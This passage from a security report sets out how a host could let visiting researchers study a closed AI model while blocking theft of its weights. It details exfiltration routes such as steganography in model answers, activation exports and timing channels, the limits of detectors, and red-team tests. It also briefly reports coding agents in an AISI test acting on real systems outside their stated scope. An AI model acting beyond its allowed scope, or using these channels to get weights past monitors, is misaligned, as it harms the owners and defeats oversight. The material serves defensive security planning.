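If hidden messages can make up at most a tenth of the text sent out, a cap of 1 GB a day limits the attacker to 100 MB of hidden data a day, and copying the weights takes at least 1,440 days. If the host has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each day, the attacker has about a 24 per cent chance of finishing in that time. If the daily chance of noticing is 1 per cent, the attacker's chance falls to less than one in a million. This calculation treats the daily chance as fixed, although an attacker who sends more data would probably be easier to notice.

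### Making slow thefts less useful

If a thief needs two years to copy the weights, the model will be two years old by the time the copy is complete. The host can also make the copied pieces harder to assemble. In many models, it can reorder the weights inside a layer without changing the answers, as long as it reorders the neighbouring weights to match. Redwood Research suggests doing this regularly, so that pieces copied in different weeks don't fit together.

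Brown and colleagues tested a related method that repeatedly transforms the matrices used in attention. They found that an attacker could, with little effort, put a single layer into a standard form and make it work again. Rebuilding a whole model that way was much harder, so the method may slow a thief down but does not guarantee protection.

Frequent reordering could also interfere with research. A probe trained on Monday would fail on Tuesday if the host had shuffled the entries of the activations overnight, so the host's server would have to restore the original order before giving activations to visitors.

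A watermark can help trace stolen weights, though it doesn't stop the theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer's weights, enough to record the place and time of a copy, and could still read it after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test the watermark against someone trying to remove it. A host that lets visitors' code handle weights could mark each project's copy differently and later find out which one leaked.

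### Screens and coding assistants

The cap has to count all data that leaves the facility, including easily overlooked data such as the video stream a remote visitor receives when using a desktop inside it. At 5 megabits per second, the rate that Brown and colleagues assume for high-definition video, an eight-hour day comes to 18 GB. If an attacker could hide data in a tenth of that stream, one visitor's screen could leak a compressed copy of the model in 80 such days. A host with a tight cap therefore has to give remote visitors a text-only connection or have them come to the site.

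Data can also leave through AI coding assistants that run outside the facility, since they receive the visitor's code, error messages and often the results. An agent that sends 200,000 tokens (roughly 800 KB) with each request sends about 800 MB a day at a thousand requests. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, rules out such assistants at the fourth of its five security levels. A host can run an assistant on its own machines instead.

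The timing of messages can also carry information. An attacker might send a reply slightly early to mean 1 or slightly late to mean 0. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths.

Some honest visitors need to take out more text than a tight cap allows. A hundred million tokens of model answers take up about 200 MB at 17 bits per token. The host can compress them by keeping the same small public model on both sides of the boundary. That model predicts each next token, and the sender transmits only what the receiver needs to correct the prediction. A token that the small model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so an easily predicted token takes almost none. In a preliminary experiment that Redwood Research describes, this method used less than one bit per token, which would reduce the 200 MB to under 13 MB.

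Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed text with a small language model and halved the compressed size by adapting that model to each subject. They reduced it further by asking a model to rewrite its answers briefly. Visiting researchers usually need the exact words, so rewriting would suit few of them. Compression also does little for tables of measurements, which a language model can't predict well.

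### Why activation exports defeat the cap

The visitors training the sparse autoencoder might ask to take their activations home and train on their own university's processors. The activations total 10 TB, five times the size of the model, and exporting them at the cap of 1 GB a day would take 27 years. The host could allow the request only by exempting them from the cap.

A file of five trillion activations is too large to inspect by eye, and weights mixed in among them would look like more numbers. An attacker who replaced 1.5 per cent of the file with compressed weights could take the whole model. The host could recompute a sample of the activations and compare them, but an attacker might hide data in the last digits, which vary slightly between runs even without tampering.

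Even an untampered file can reveal weights. As described earlier, a visitor with enough inputs X and outputs Y of a single weight matrix W can calculate W = YX⁻¹. In the example model, 10,000 input-output pairs take up 400 MB and are enough to recover a 200 MB matrix.

Exports from a single point in the model don't normally allow this calculation, because the visitor has only the inputs or only the outputs. The exception is the point before the first layer. In many models, the activation there is just a row of a table, chosen by the token, and the visitor knows the token. Exporting that activation once for each of 100,000 tokens reveals the entire table and takes only 2 GB.

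The rule that visitors may read only between whole layers prevents this exact calculation elsewhere in the model. But two projects that export neighbouring points could still pool their data to train an imitation of the layer in between, even if each export is harmless alone. The host should therefore record which layers and texts each project exports.

Rounding the outputs adds errors E, so the visitor recovers W + EX⁻¹ instead of W. The errors in the recovered matrix are larger when the inputs are similar to one another, because X⁻¹ then has large entries. For a small export, this may spoil the result. But with more input-output pairs than unknowns, the visitor can find the matrix that best fits all of them, and random errors largely cancel. The remaining errors are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so 500 million pairs give errors about 220 times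 smaller than 10,000 pairs do.

Deliberate noise works in much the same way. Noise in the inputs also distorts the estimate, but a visitor who knows how much noise the host added can correct for the distortion. Enough noise to protect the weights could hide the faint, rare features that the autoencoder is meant to find. An approximate copy of the weights may be enough for a thief, since the compression results suggest that further training can repair some of the damage.

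A byte cap on exports also limits how much activations can reveal about the weights, and it sets a firmer limit than noise does, as long as the host grants no exemptions. A 20 GB export can't carry more than 20 GB of information about the weights, however cleverly someone chooses the activations.

### Training inside and releasing the result

The autoencoder project can keep its activations in the facility, train there and release only the finished network. At 4 GB, the network is 2,500 times smaller than its training data, but exporting it would still take four days at 1 GB a day, or 200 days at 20 MB a day. The full set of 36 autoencoders mentioned earlier would be as large as a compressed copy of the model.

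Visitors often don't need to take out the whole autoencoder. Each of its 100,000 features takes up 40 KB, which holds one list of numbers used to detect the feature and another used to rebuild the activation. If a paper discusses 500 features, the visitors can take just those, which total 20 MB, and leave the rest inside. Other researchers could then check the published features, and the host could let them query the full autoencoder inside the facility.

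Storing the autoencoder's numbers less precisely also helps. At 4 bits each, they take up 1 GB in total. The visitors should test this smaller version before they leave the facility, since the lost precision may change which features activate.

### Release checks by people

A cap doesn't look at what it lets through, so a host also needs someone to check the content. OpenSAFELY, the English health-records platform, has two people check each request to release results, and a host could adapt that process:

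1. The visitor submits a result as plain text, a table or the data behind a plot, and states what it is.
2. Software compares the file's type and size with what the project declared, then rounds the numbers to the precision the research needs.
3. The software draws any plots itself, because a finished image can hide data in its pixels.
4. One person checks that the result matches the visitor's description, and a second approves it.
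5. The host keeps a copy of the file and subtracts its size from the allowance.

Rounding results removes much of the room for hidden data. The activation-patching experiment described earlier produces 2,000 scores, which take up 16 KB at the usual 64 bits each. Rounded to three significant digits, they need only about 10 bits each, or 2.5 KB in all. Visitors don't need the discarded digits. Even without rounding, an attacker would need nine million such tables to hide a compressed copy of the model.

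People are good at noticing results that don't belong. If a visitor asks to export a table of accuracies but submits a 200 MB file, they have probably saved a block of weights by mistake, and a checker can ask about it. But nobody can look at a 4 GB autoencoder and rule out that it contains something else. Software filters don't solve this either. Rinberg and colleagues describe filters that flag long runs of digits in a model's answers, but at a research facility these would flag nearly every honest result, since most results are long runs of digits.

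Checking results takes much less work than reviewing code. If each of the 40 visitors makes one request a week and two people each spend half an hour on it, checking takes 40 hours a week. Two people could do this at the five hours of careful reading a day assumed earlier, whereas reviewing the visitors' code took 16 people. The host can reduce the work further by releasing very small results automatically, as long as they count towards the cap and someone checks a random sample.

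### Checking that answers match honest inference

An attacker who controls the model's server can hide weights inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. Where the model might equally well write "big" or "large", for example, the choice can carry one bit. A person reading the answer would see nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, developed a way to detect this:

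1. A gateway logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed, a number that fixes the random choices the model makes while writing.
2. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random.
3. It runs the same model over each prompt and answer and works out which token an honest server would have chosen at each position.
4. It flags tokens that an honest server would be very unlikely to choose.

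Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. The server can also check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

The method would be exact if the same seed always produced the same output, but tiny rounding differences between runs occasionally change a token. In the tests, about 2 per cent of positions had more than one plausible token, and an attacker can hide information only at these positions without raising suspicion. If a position has k acceptable tokens, choosing among them carries at most log₂ k bits. Two options at one position in 50 therefore give an attacker 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 when nobody checks.

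That is a simplified estimate. The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, the measured limit was less than 0.5 per cent of the information an unchecked attacker could send, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. In the paper's example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The rate of false alarms is less clear. In one place the paper puts the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged at under 10⁻², and in another at 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. A 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at the higher rate, while only about one answer in 20 would contain any at the lower rate. A host would need to measure the rate on its own model before deciding how many flagged tokens should trigger an investigation.

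The method also requires that the attacker not control the logs, the seeds or the verification server. That server holds another copy of the weights, but it only has to send out verdicts, so the host can give it its own extremely small outbound data limit.

The bigger limitation for a facility with visitors is that the check compares a run with an honest repeat of the same run. If a visitor's program hides weights in its results, the verification server will run the same program, get the same results and find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues say their method doesn't cover weights that leak through intended behaviour. The check therefore protects the host against a tampered server, but not against a malicious program that the server runs correctly.

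It is most useful where the host's own software produces all the output, as with a fixed query interface. It could also help when model servers send activations to separate research machines. Rinberg and colleagues mention a related method that reduces activations to short fingerprints, which a verifier can compare with its own run. In tests, two tokens were enough to reveal that a server was using a lower-precision copy of the model. Nobody has shown how much data an attacker could still hide in the last digits. If one bit in every 16 went unchecked, an attacker could hide 625 GB in the 10 TB for the autoencoder project. That data would still have to pass the cap to leave the facility.

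### Rooms without devices

In a room set up like RAND's isolated networks, where nobody may bring electronics in or out, the data visitors view doesn't count towards the cap. They can scroll through activations, plot weight matrices and change what they look at as often as they like.

Redwood Research proposes a similar arrangement with three zones. The model is in the innermost zone, approved researchers work in the next, and a cap limits how much can pass from each zone to the one outside it. The cap around the model can be high enough for research, while the cap around the researchers' zone can be very low.

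People then become the main way for data to leave. A memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold more than 144 GB. Redwood Research suggests using a single entrance, searching and scanning everyone who leaves, and having people work in groups whose members watch one another. Its essay acknowledges that someone could still smuggle out a storage device that contains no metal. The essay's example of five people per group would suit occasional maintenance better than 40 visitors working every day.

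Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce these measures in stages. At their third security level, which covers insiders, staff can't use their own devices for AI research or plug in removable storage. The fourth adds exit searches and bans outside devices and wireless internet from secure research areas. Most university visitors bring a laptop, so a host following even the third level would have to lend them machines.

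The 20 experts in that study disagreed about how much security is needed. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against radio signals, were necessary or worth the cost. Most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. The experts largely agreed that strong security burdens researchers, but not on whether the burden is justified.

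A visiting researcher who can work only in the room can't check a long training job from home or show a colleague a strange plot over a call. People who can't come for three months, for instance because they have young children or can't get a visa, would be excluded altogether.

### Secrets that are too small for a cap

A cap on outgoing data protects weights because they are large, but it doesn't protect a model's architecture, since the width, number of layers and number of attention heads fit in a text message. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that valuable ideas often lack a "size defense". Their example is the attention mechanism, which someone could explain in a phone call.

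Even honest research results can reveal secrets about a model's architecture. Anyone who downloads the published deception probe from the example host can work out the model's width, because the probe has 10,001 numbers, one more than the width. A plot with one point per layer reveals the number of layers.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately. A thief who steals a new training method needs computing power and skilled engineers to build a model with it, but can reuse the method for later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing sensitive knowledge among groups so that each person learns only what their work requires.

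For visitors, this means deciding before a project starts which facts they may learn and which they may publish. The fourth security level in the same report includes review of publications. Visitors may reasonably worry that a host could use that review to block embarrassing findings. The host can limit this risk by listing the protected facts in advance, such as the model's width or training method, and agreeing not to object to anything else.

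The host could also stop protecting some secrets. If every visitor who reads activations will learn the model's width, keeping it secret from the public depends on all 40 of them staying silent for years. A developer might do better to publish the width and focus on protecting the training methods, which most visitors never need to see.

### The four projects under a cap

Output limits barely affect the deception probe. Probes for all 100 of the model's layers total 2 MB, a tenth of a day's allowance even if the limit is 20 MB a day. The visitors may also want to take the model's answers, which are larger but compress well.

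The sparse autoencoder project changes the most. The visitors can't take the activations, so all the training happens on the host's processors. They can easily take a few hundred features, but they can take the complete autoencoder only if the host sets aside a large part of its allowance. Once they return to their university, they will depend on the host to answer questions about the features they left behind. If the host deletes the autoencoder or withdraws the model, nobody will be able to repeat the work.

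The cap may be the most useful protection for the attention project. The visitors' GPU kernel runs where it could read the weights, and few reviewers can tell whether it does. But the project needs to export only a few megabytes of statistics. At 5 MB a week for 12 weeks, it would export 60 MB. Even if every byte were stolen weights, that would be 0.04 per cent of a compressed copy.

Weight analysis benefits in the same way, as long as the visitors export only summaries. The example model has room for at most 10,000 matrices of 100 million weights, and all their singular values would take up 200 MB. Exporting them would use the facility's entire allowance of 20 MB a day for ten days, so the visitors would have to choose which ones they need or round them heavily. The directions that go with the singular values take up much more space and reveal more about the weights. The 50 strongest on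 each side of every matrix would take up 20 GB, and combined with the singular values they would give an approximate version of each matrix. The visitors could study those directions on a screen in the isolated room and describe them in their paper, but could not publish the numbers.

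## Choosing a route for each project and testing the result

A cap on outgoing data applies equally to all visitors, but only some of their projects need direct access to the weights. It is safer to start every project on fixed queries and allow more access only when the visitors can show what they need that the queries don't provide.

### Three questions that decide the route

The host can offer four routes: fixed queries, restricted programs, reviewed code on a separate machine that holds no weights, and supervised work beside the weights. One question settles each move:

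1. Fixed queries to a restricted program: does the experiment need a calculation that the existing calls can't perform, even in combination?
2. Restricted program to reviewed code on a separate machine: does it need software that the visitors can't rebuild from approved operations, or that would run too slowly if they did?
3. Separate machine to supervised work beside the weights: does it have to read the weights, or values that exist only inside a layer while the model runs, and has an open model failed to answer the question?

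Visitors should test whether they need to run their own code by first trying the experiment through the existing interface. If the host runs an open-weight model behind the same interface, they can try it there and submit the version that failed, with the reason. The reason should be specific, such as "no call returns the average over heads" rather than "we need more flexibility". Permission should cover only that experiment and expire when it ends, for example after two weeks, while the rest of the project keeps its existing access.

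Decisions have to be quick because a two-week wait uses up a sixth of a three-month stay. Brundage and colleagues recommend that access agreements for auditors state when access may expand, shrink or end, and that an independent mediator settle disputes quickly. A research host could adopt both ideas.

The order of the two middle routes is debatable. A restricted program runs on the server that holds the model, so a flaw in one approved operation could expose the weights. Code on a separate machine would have to break the host's server program to reach the weights, but it can collect activations in bulk and use them to train imitations of the model's layers. A host that doubts its approved operations are safe could reasonably swap the two routes.

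Keeping most visitors away from the weights also makes it less likely that a stolen login will give access to them. Under the earlier assumptions, an intruder has a 33 per cent chance of getting into at least one of the 40 accounts in a year. If only ten of those accounts could reach the weights, the chance of an intruder getting into at least one of the ten would be about 10 per cent. If those ten visitors could reach the weights only from a guarded room, a stolen password would not be enough to get to them.

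### What each measure protects against

The first five columns rate how well each measure would keep the weights inside if the host relied on it alone. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested the measures against one another.

| Measure | Malicious visitors | Stolen accounts | Mistakes | Custom GPU kernels | Large exports | Research freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed queries | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong (bans them) | Partial | Low |
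| Restricted programs | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong (bans them) | Partial | Medium |
| Code review | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak | Medium |
| Sandbox, weights elsewhere | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | High |
| Sandbox, weights inside | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Very high |
| Output cap | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | High for small results |

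A cap alone is not enough, although the last row might suggest it is. It doesn't protect the model's architecture or stop visitors from spying on one another, and it does nothing if someone carries a memory card past the guards. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed strongly about limits on output. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and hardly burdened legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

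To avoid depending on one measure, RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3 and four at SL4, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. A host would have two layers if it kept the weights on a separate machine from the visitors' code and capped the output. Letting visitors work on the same machine as the weights removes the first layer, which is the main reason to make such sessions rare.

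### Routes and daily exports for the four projects

The deception probe project stays on fixed queries, including the calls for fine-tuning. The sparse autoencoder project does too, unless the visitors are inventing a new type, in which case it moves to a separate machine. Weight analysis starts with a call that returns singular values. If any look odd, the visitors can study the matrices they came from in an isolated room, with host staff present and no more than 100 matrices loaded at a time. The attention project should use a separate machine as far as it can.

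The exports below are for a 12-week stay, assuming the probe group exports a full set of probes every week and 10 million tokens of answers, the autoencoder group exports 500 features with 10 MB of example texts, and the weight group exports the singular values of 1,000 matrices.

| Project | Route | Total export | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | Fixed queries | 44 MB | 0.5 MB |
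| Sparse autoencoder | Separate machine | 30 MB | 0.4 MB |
| Attention experiment | Separate machine, then staff if necessary | 60 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Weight analysis | Fixed queries, then supervised sessions | 20 MB | 0.2 MB |
| All four | | 154 MB | 1.8 MB |

This is less than a tenth of the 20 MB a day that the earlier calculation allowed. If every exported byte were stolen weights, the thief would have about 0.1 per cent of a compressed copy after 12 weeks. In this example, the experts who said output limits hardly burden legitimate users are right about three projects.

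The autoencoder project is the exception. If the visitors took the whole network at 4 bits per number, the average would rise to 13.5 MB a day, which fits under the cap but leaves little for anyone else. At full precision, the average would be 49 MB a day, more than twice the cap.

Averages also don't show the rush at the end of a visit. If all four groups waited until their last week to request their results, exporting 154 MB would take almost eight days. Visitors should therefore export results throughout their stay.

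### The attention project

The attention project is still the hardest to support. Weight analysis can work with a small part of the weights, but the attention kernel was written to run inside the complete model, where it can read everything.

The visitors should first run the kernel on an open-weight model, which poses no security risk to the host. Attention patterns were very similar across the models that Chlenski and colleagues compared, so some findings may carry over. If the result is interesting, a restricted program can check it on the closed model with a few hundred texts, using the slower mode that writes the patterns to memory. Otherwise, the project may not need the closed model.

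For larger samples, the host could send the queries and keys to a separate machine, where the visitors' kernel would rebuild the patterns. At about three seconds per text, 5,000 texts would take a little over four hours, but a million would take 37 days. In exchange, the project would have to give up access to activations, its own and other groups'.

If that is still too slow, a member of the host's staff can run the kernel beside the weights and return the statistics. The kernel can read the same memory whoever launches it, so it still needs the same review and cap. The advantage for the host is that no visitor has a login or a live session on the model's machines, and nobody can change the code after approval. Visitors work more slowly and depend on an engineer who may not care about their question.

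A host that follows RAND's SL4 has no further option, because SL4 never allows third parties access to the weights or to the protected area that holds them. Its staff would have to run the weight analysis too. A host at SL3 could allow a supervised session for the kernel, but should expect to do so a few times a year at most.

These assignments also reduce the work of reviewing code. Only the autoencoder and attention groups regularly submit code, which makes 20 visitors if each project has ten. If each visitor makes four changes a day, and three of those are to settings that need no new approval, reviewers have 20 changes to read. At half an hour per change, that is ten hours of work a day, enough for two reviewers. If all 40 visitors submitted every change, the work would take 16 reviewers.

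### Running the facility day to day

Hurel and colleagues match each of seven risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls and say who is responsible for them. The controls most relevant to visitors are below.

| Stage | Control | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | Security assessment of the visitor's organisation | Joint |
| Before the visit | Agreement to report breaches | Joint |
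| During the visit | Hardware security keys and the fewest possible permissions | Developer |
| During the visit | Logging and review of sessions | Joint |
| During the visit | Review of query patterns | Developer |
| At the end | Automatic expiry of credentials | Developer |
| At the end | Termination checklist and search for dormant accounts | Joint |
| At the end | Destruction of data | Joint |

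In the full list, developers are responsible for all the technical controls and one set of procedures, and they share responsibility for everything else with the evaluators. Each side could easily assume that the other has done the shared work, so the agreement should name a person for each item. The list also doesn't cover a neutral host, which would have to divide the developer's duties with the company that owns the weights.

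Credentials should expire automatically. At SL3, RAND allows nobody persistent access, and Charnock and colleagues point to industries that give auditors temporary accounts that disable themselves. A host could have logins expire after a day, permissions for a route after two weeks, and accounts on the visitor's last day. But a notebook kernel that is already running may continue after the login expires, and tokens saved in scripts can keep working. To close an account, the host therefore has to stop its jobs, cancel its tokens and decide what happens to its files. Hurel and colleagues rate access to computing infrastructure as the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

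Logs should record who connected, which files they opened and what they ran. From SL2 up, RAND calls for recording sensitive actions in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. At SL4, the logs go over a one-way hardware link to a separate network, so even an attacker who controls every machine on the visitors' side can't change logs already sent.

The host also needs a ledger of exports. Each entry should list the visitor, the project, the file's size and hash, the layers and texts it came from, and the two people who approved it. By keeping running totals for each person, project and university, the host could spot visitors who are collecting neighbouring layers between them. It should keep the ledger after people leave, because a colleague may arrive next year to collect the rest. It can also check the ledger each day against the count from the device that measures outgoing bytes.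 If the device counted 25 MB and the ledger lists 18 MB, the host has to account for the other 7 MB.

New query types also need a standard process. A visitor proposes a call and shows that it works on the open model, an engineer writes it, and a second person tries to extract weights by combining it with the existing calls. RAND requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and at SL4 it adds a wait of at least 24 hours so that an attacker with several staff accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight. Calls that more than one project wants should come first. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one liaison to manage requests from outside evaluators, so that they don't go to whichever employee answers first.

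### Trying to steal a dummy model

Before admitting anyone, the host should hire outsiders to attack the facility. At SL3, RAND calls for a highly skilled external team that receives employee credentials, the system's design and code, and any further access it requests. The team should also pose as visitors. Some testers would get ordinary accounts on each route, while others would get several accounts from one made-up university or a login to use as if they had stolen it from an honest colleague.

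Testers should target a dummy set of weights. The host fills a 2 TB file with random numbers arranged like the real weights and loads it on the real servers. The dummy model outputs gibberish, but testers can still try to recover one of its matrices through permitted queries, and the host can check their result against the file. Random numbers don't compress, so the test also needs a 144 GB file to stand in for a compressed copy. If every block of both files carries its own number and hash, the host can identify any data that gets out.

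At 20 MB a day, copying out even the smaller file would take 20 years, so testers can't try the whole transfer. They can instead spend a week getting out as much data as possible. The cap allows 140 MB in that time, so if they get out more, they have found a way around it.

RAND tests each layer separately and counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system's security. One team should therefore start with an ordinary visitor's access, another with full control of a research machine, and a third with full control of the model server, where the cap and the guards are the only remaining defenses. Somebody should also try to carry a memory card out of the isolated room.

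RAND's SL4 adds two kinds of exfiltration test that a host with visitors should adopt even if it aims no higher than SL3. The first is an automated program inside the protected area that continually tries to copy itself and reach an internet address, which can catch a firewall rule that someone has loosened. The second is a manual test in which people start from the server that stores the weights, look for unusual ways out, and close each one they find. The manual test should follow any major change to the facility.

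The tests should cover accidents and AI agents too. The host can ask volunteers to carry out ordinary projects, then plant dummy weights in one of their results folders and see whether the release checkers notice. It should also let testers use coding agents on harmless tasks and watch what the agents contact. In July 2026, agents in an AISI test acted against real systems even though, according to OpenAI, the prompt had stated which networks were in scope.

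Staged thefts also show how quickly staff notice a theft. If they notice three of ten week-long thefts, their daily chance of noticing one is about 5 per cent, which the host can put into the earlier formula for how long a thief can last. Ten trials is a small sample, so even if staff noticed all ten, they could still be missing as many as one theft in four.

A host that already has a dummy copy of the weights can put it on a server that visitors have no reason to open and set an alarm to go off if anyone accesses the copy. RAND recommends such decoys but reports that many experts consider them ineffective. They are more likely to catch a curious visitor or a clumsy intruder than a careful one.

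AI companies have begun to allow outside testing of this sort. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and gave the company a report, though the test covered the agents' behavior rather than the removal of weights.

### Results that should stop admissions

The host should not admit visitors if any of these happens:

- Testers recover a block of dummy weights through fixed queries, a restricted program or a research machine.
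- More data arrives outside than the cap allows.
- The byte counter and the export ledger disagree, and nobody can explain why.
- A tester changes or deletes a log entry, or runs a program that leaves none.
- Code runs beside the weights without two approvals.
- An account, token or job still works after its closing time.
- One tester reads another's prompts, activations or results.
- Staff miss most of the staged thefts.

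If one route fails, the host needs to close only that route, but if the cap or the logs fail, it should close every route, since they all rely on both. After a repair, the testers should repeat the attack that worked and try variations on it, because a fix often blocks only the exact version the host has seen.

### Whether strict access spoils the research

Some researchers will object that nobody good will accept these controls. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge the danger, citing earlier work which warns that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". In RAND's interviews, the most disputed measures at the higher security levels were the ones experts expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. A host may not notice the damage, because it mostly hears from researchers whose projects fitted its rules. It should record which proposals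 it refuses, which ones visitors abandon and how many days visitors wait, and ask people who decided not to apply for their reasons.

The other objection, that the host could deceive the visitor, is harder to answer. A visitor limited to fixed queries sees only what the host's software returns. If the host is also the developer, it could supply a better-behaved version of the model or change the activations, and the visitor might never know. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies on four levels, by how much the auditors take on trust. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the next, they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

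Visitors can check some of this themselves. They can test whether the model they are studying is the one the public uses by sending the same prompts to both and comparing the answers statistically, a method that Brundage and colleagues include at their second level. They can test the interface by running the same experiment on the host's copy of an open model and on their own copy. Neither check proves that the closed model's activations are genuine, but a host that faked them would have to do so consistently across thousands of experiments.

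Logging makes the independence problem worse. Brundage and colleagues want evaluation environments in which the company can't observe or influence the tests, but a secure facility records nearly everything its visitors do. One compromise is to let security staff see only the type and size of each operation unless there is an alarm. An outside party would hold the key to the contents. The people who read the logs also shouldn't work on the model. Companies planning a merger already use similar "clean teams", who may see the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict.

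Findings also need to be repeatable after the visit ends. Charnock and colleagues argue for keeping the same version of a model available after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the work and developers can't select the most flattering runs. Storing 2 TB is cheap, but keeping 32 processors free for an old model is expensive. A host could load each retired version for one week every quarter, run the accumulated requests, and publish in advance how many years it will continue doing so.

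A neutral host has less reason to want a particular result, which answers part of the objection, although researchers still depend on the developer for the weights. That dependence may be tolerable for a study of how attention works, but it matters much more for a deception probe whose result could delay the developer's next release.
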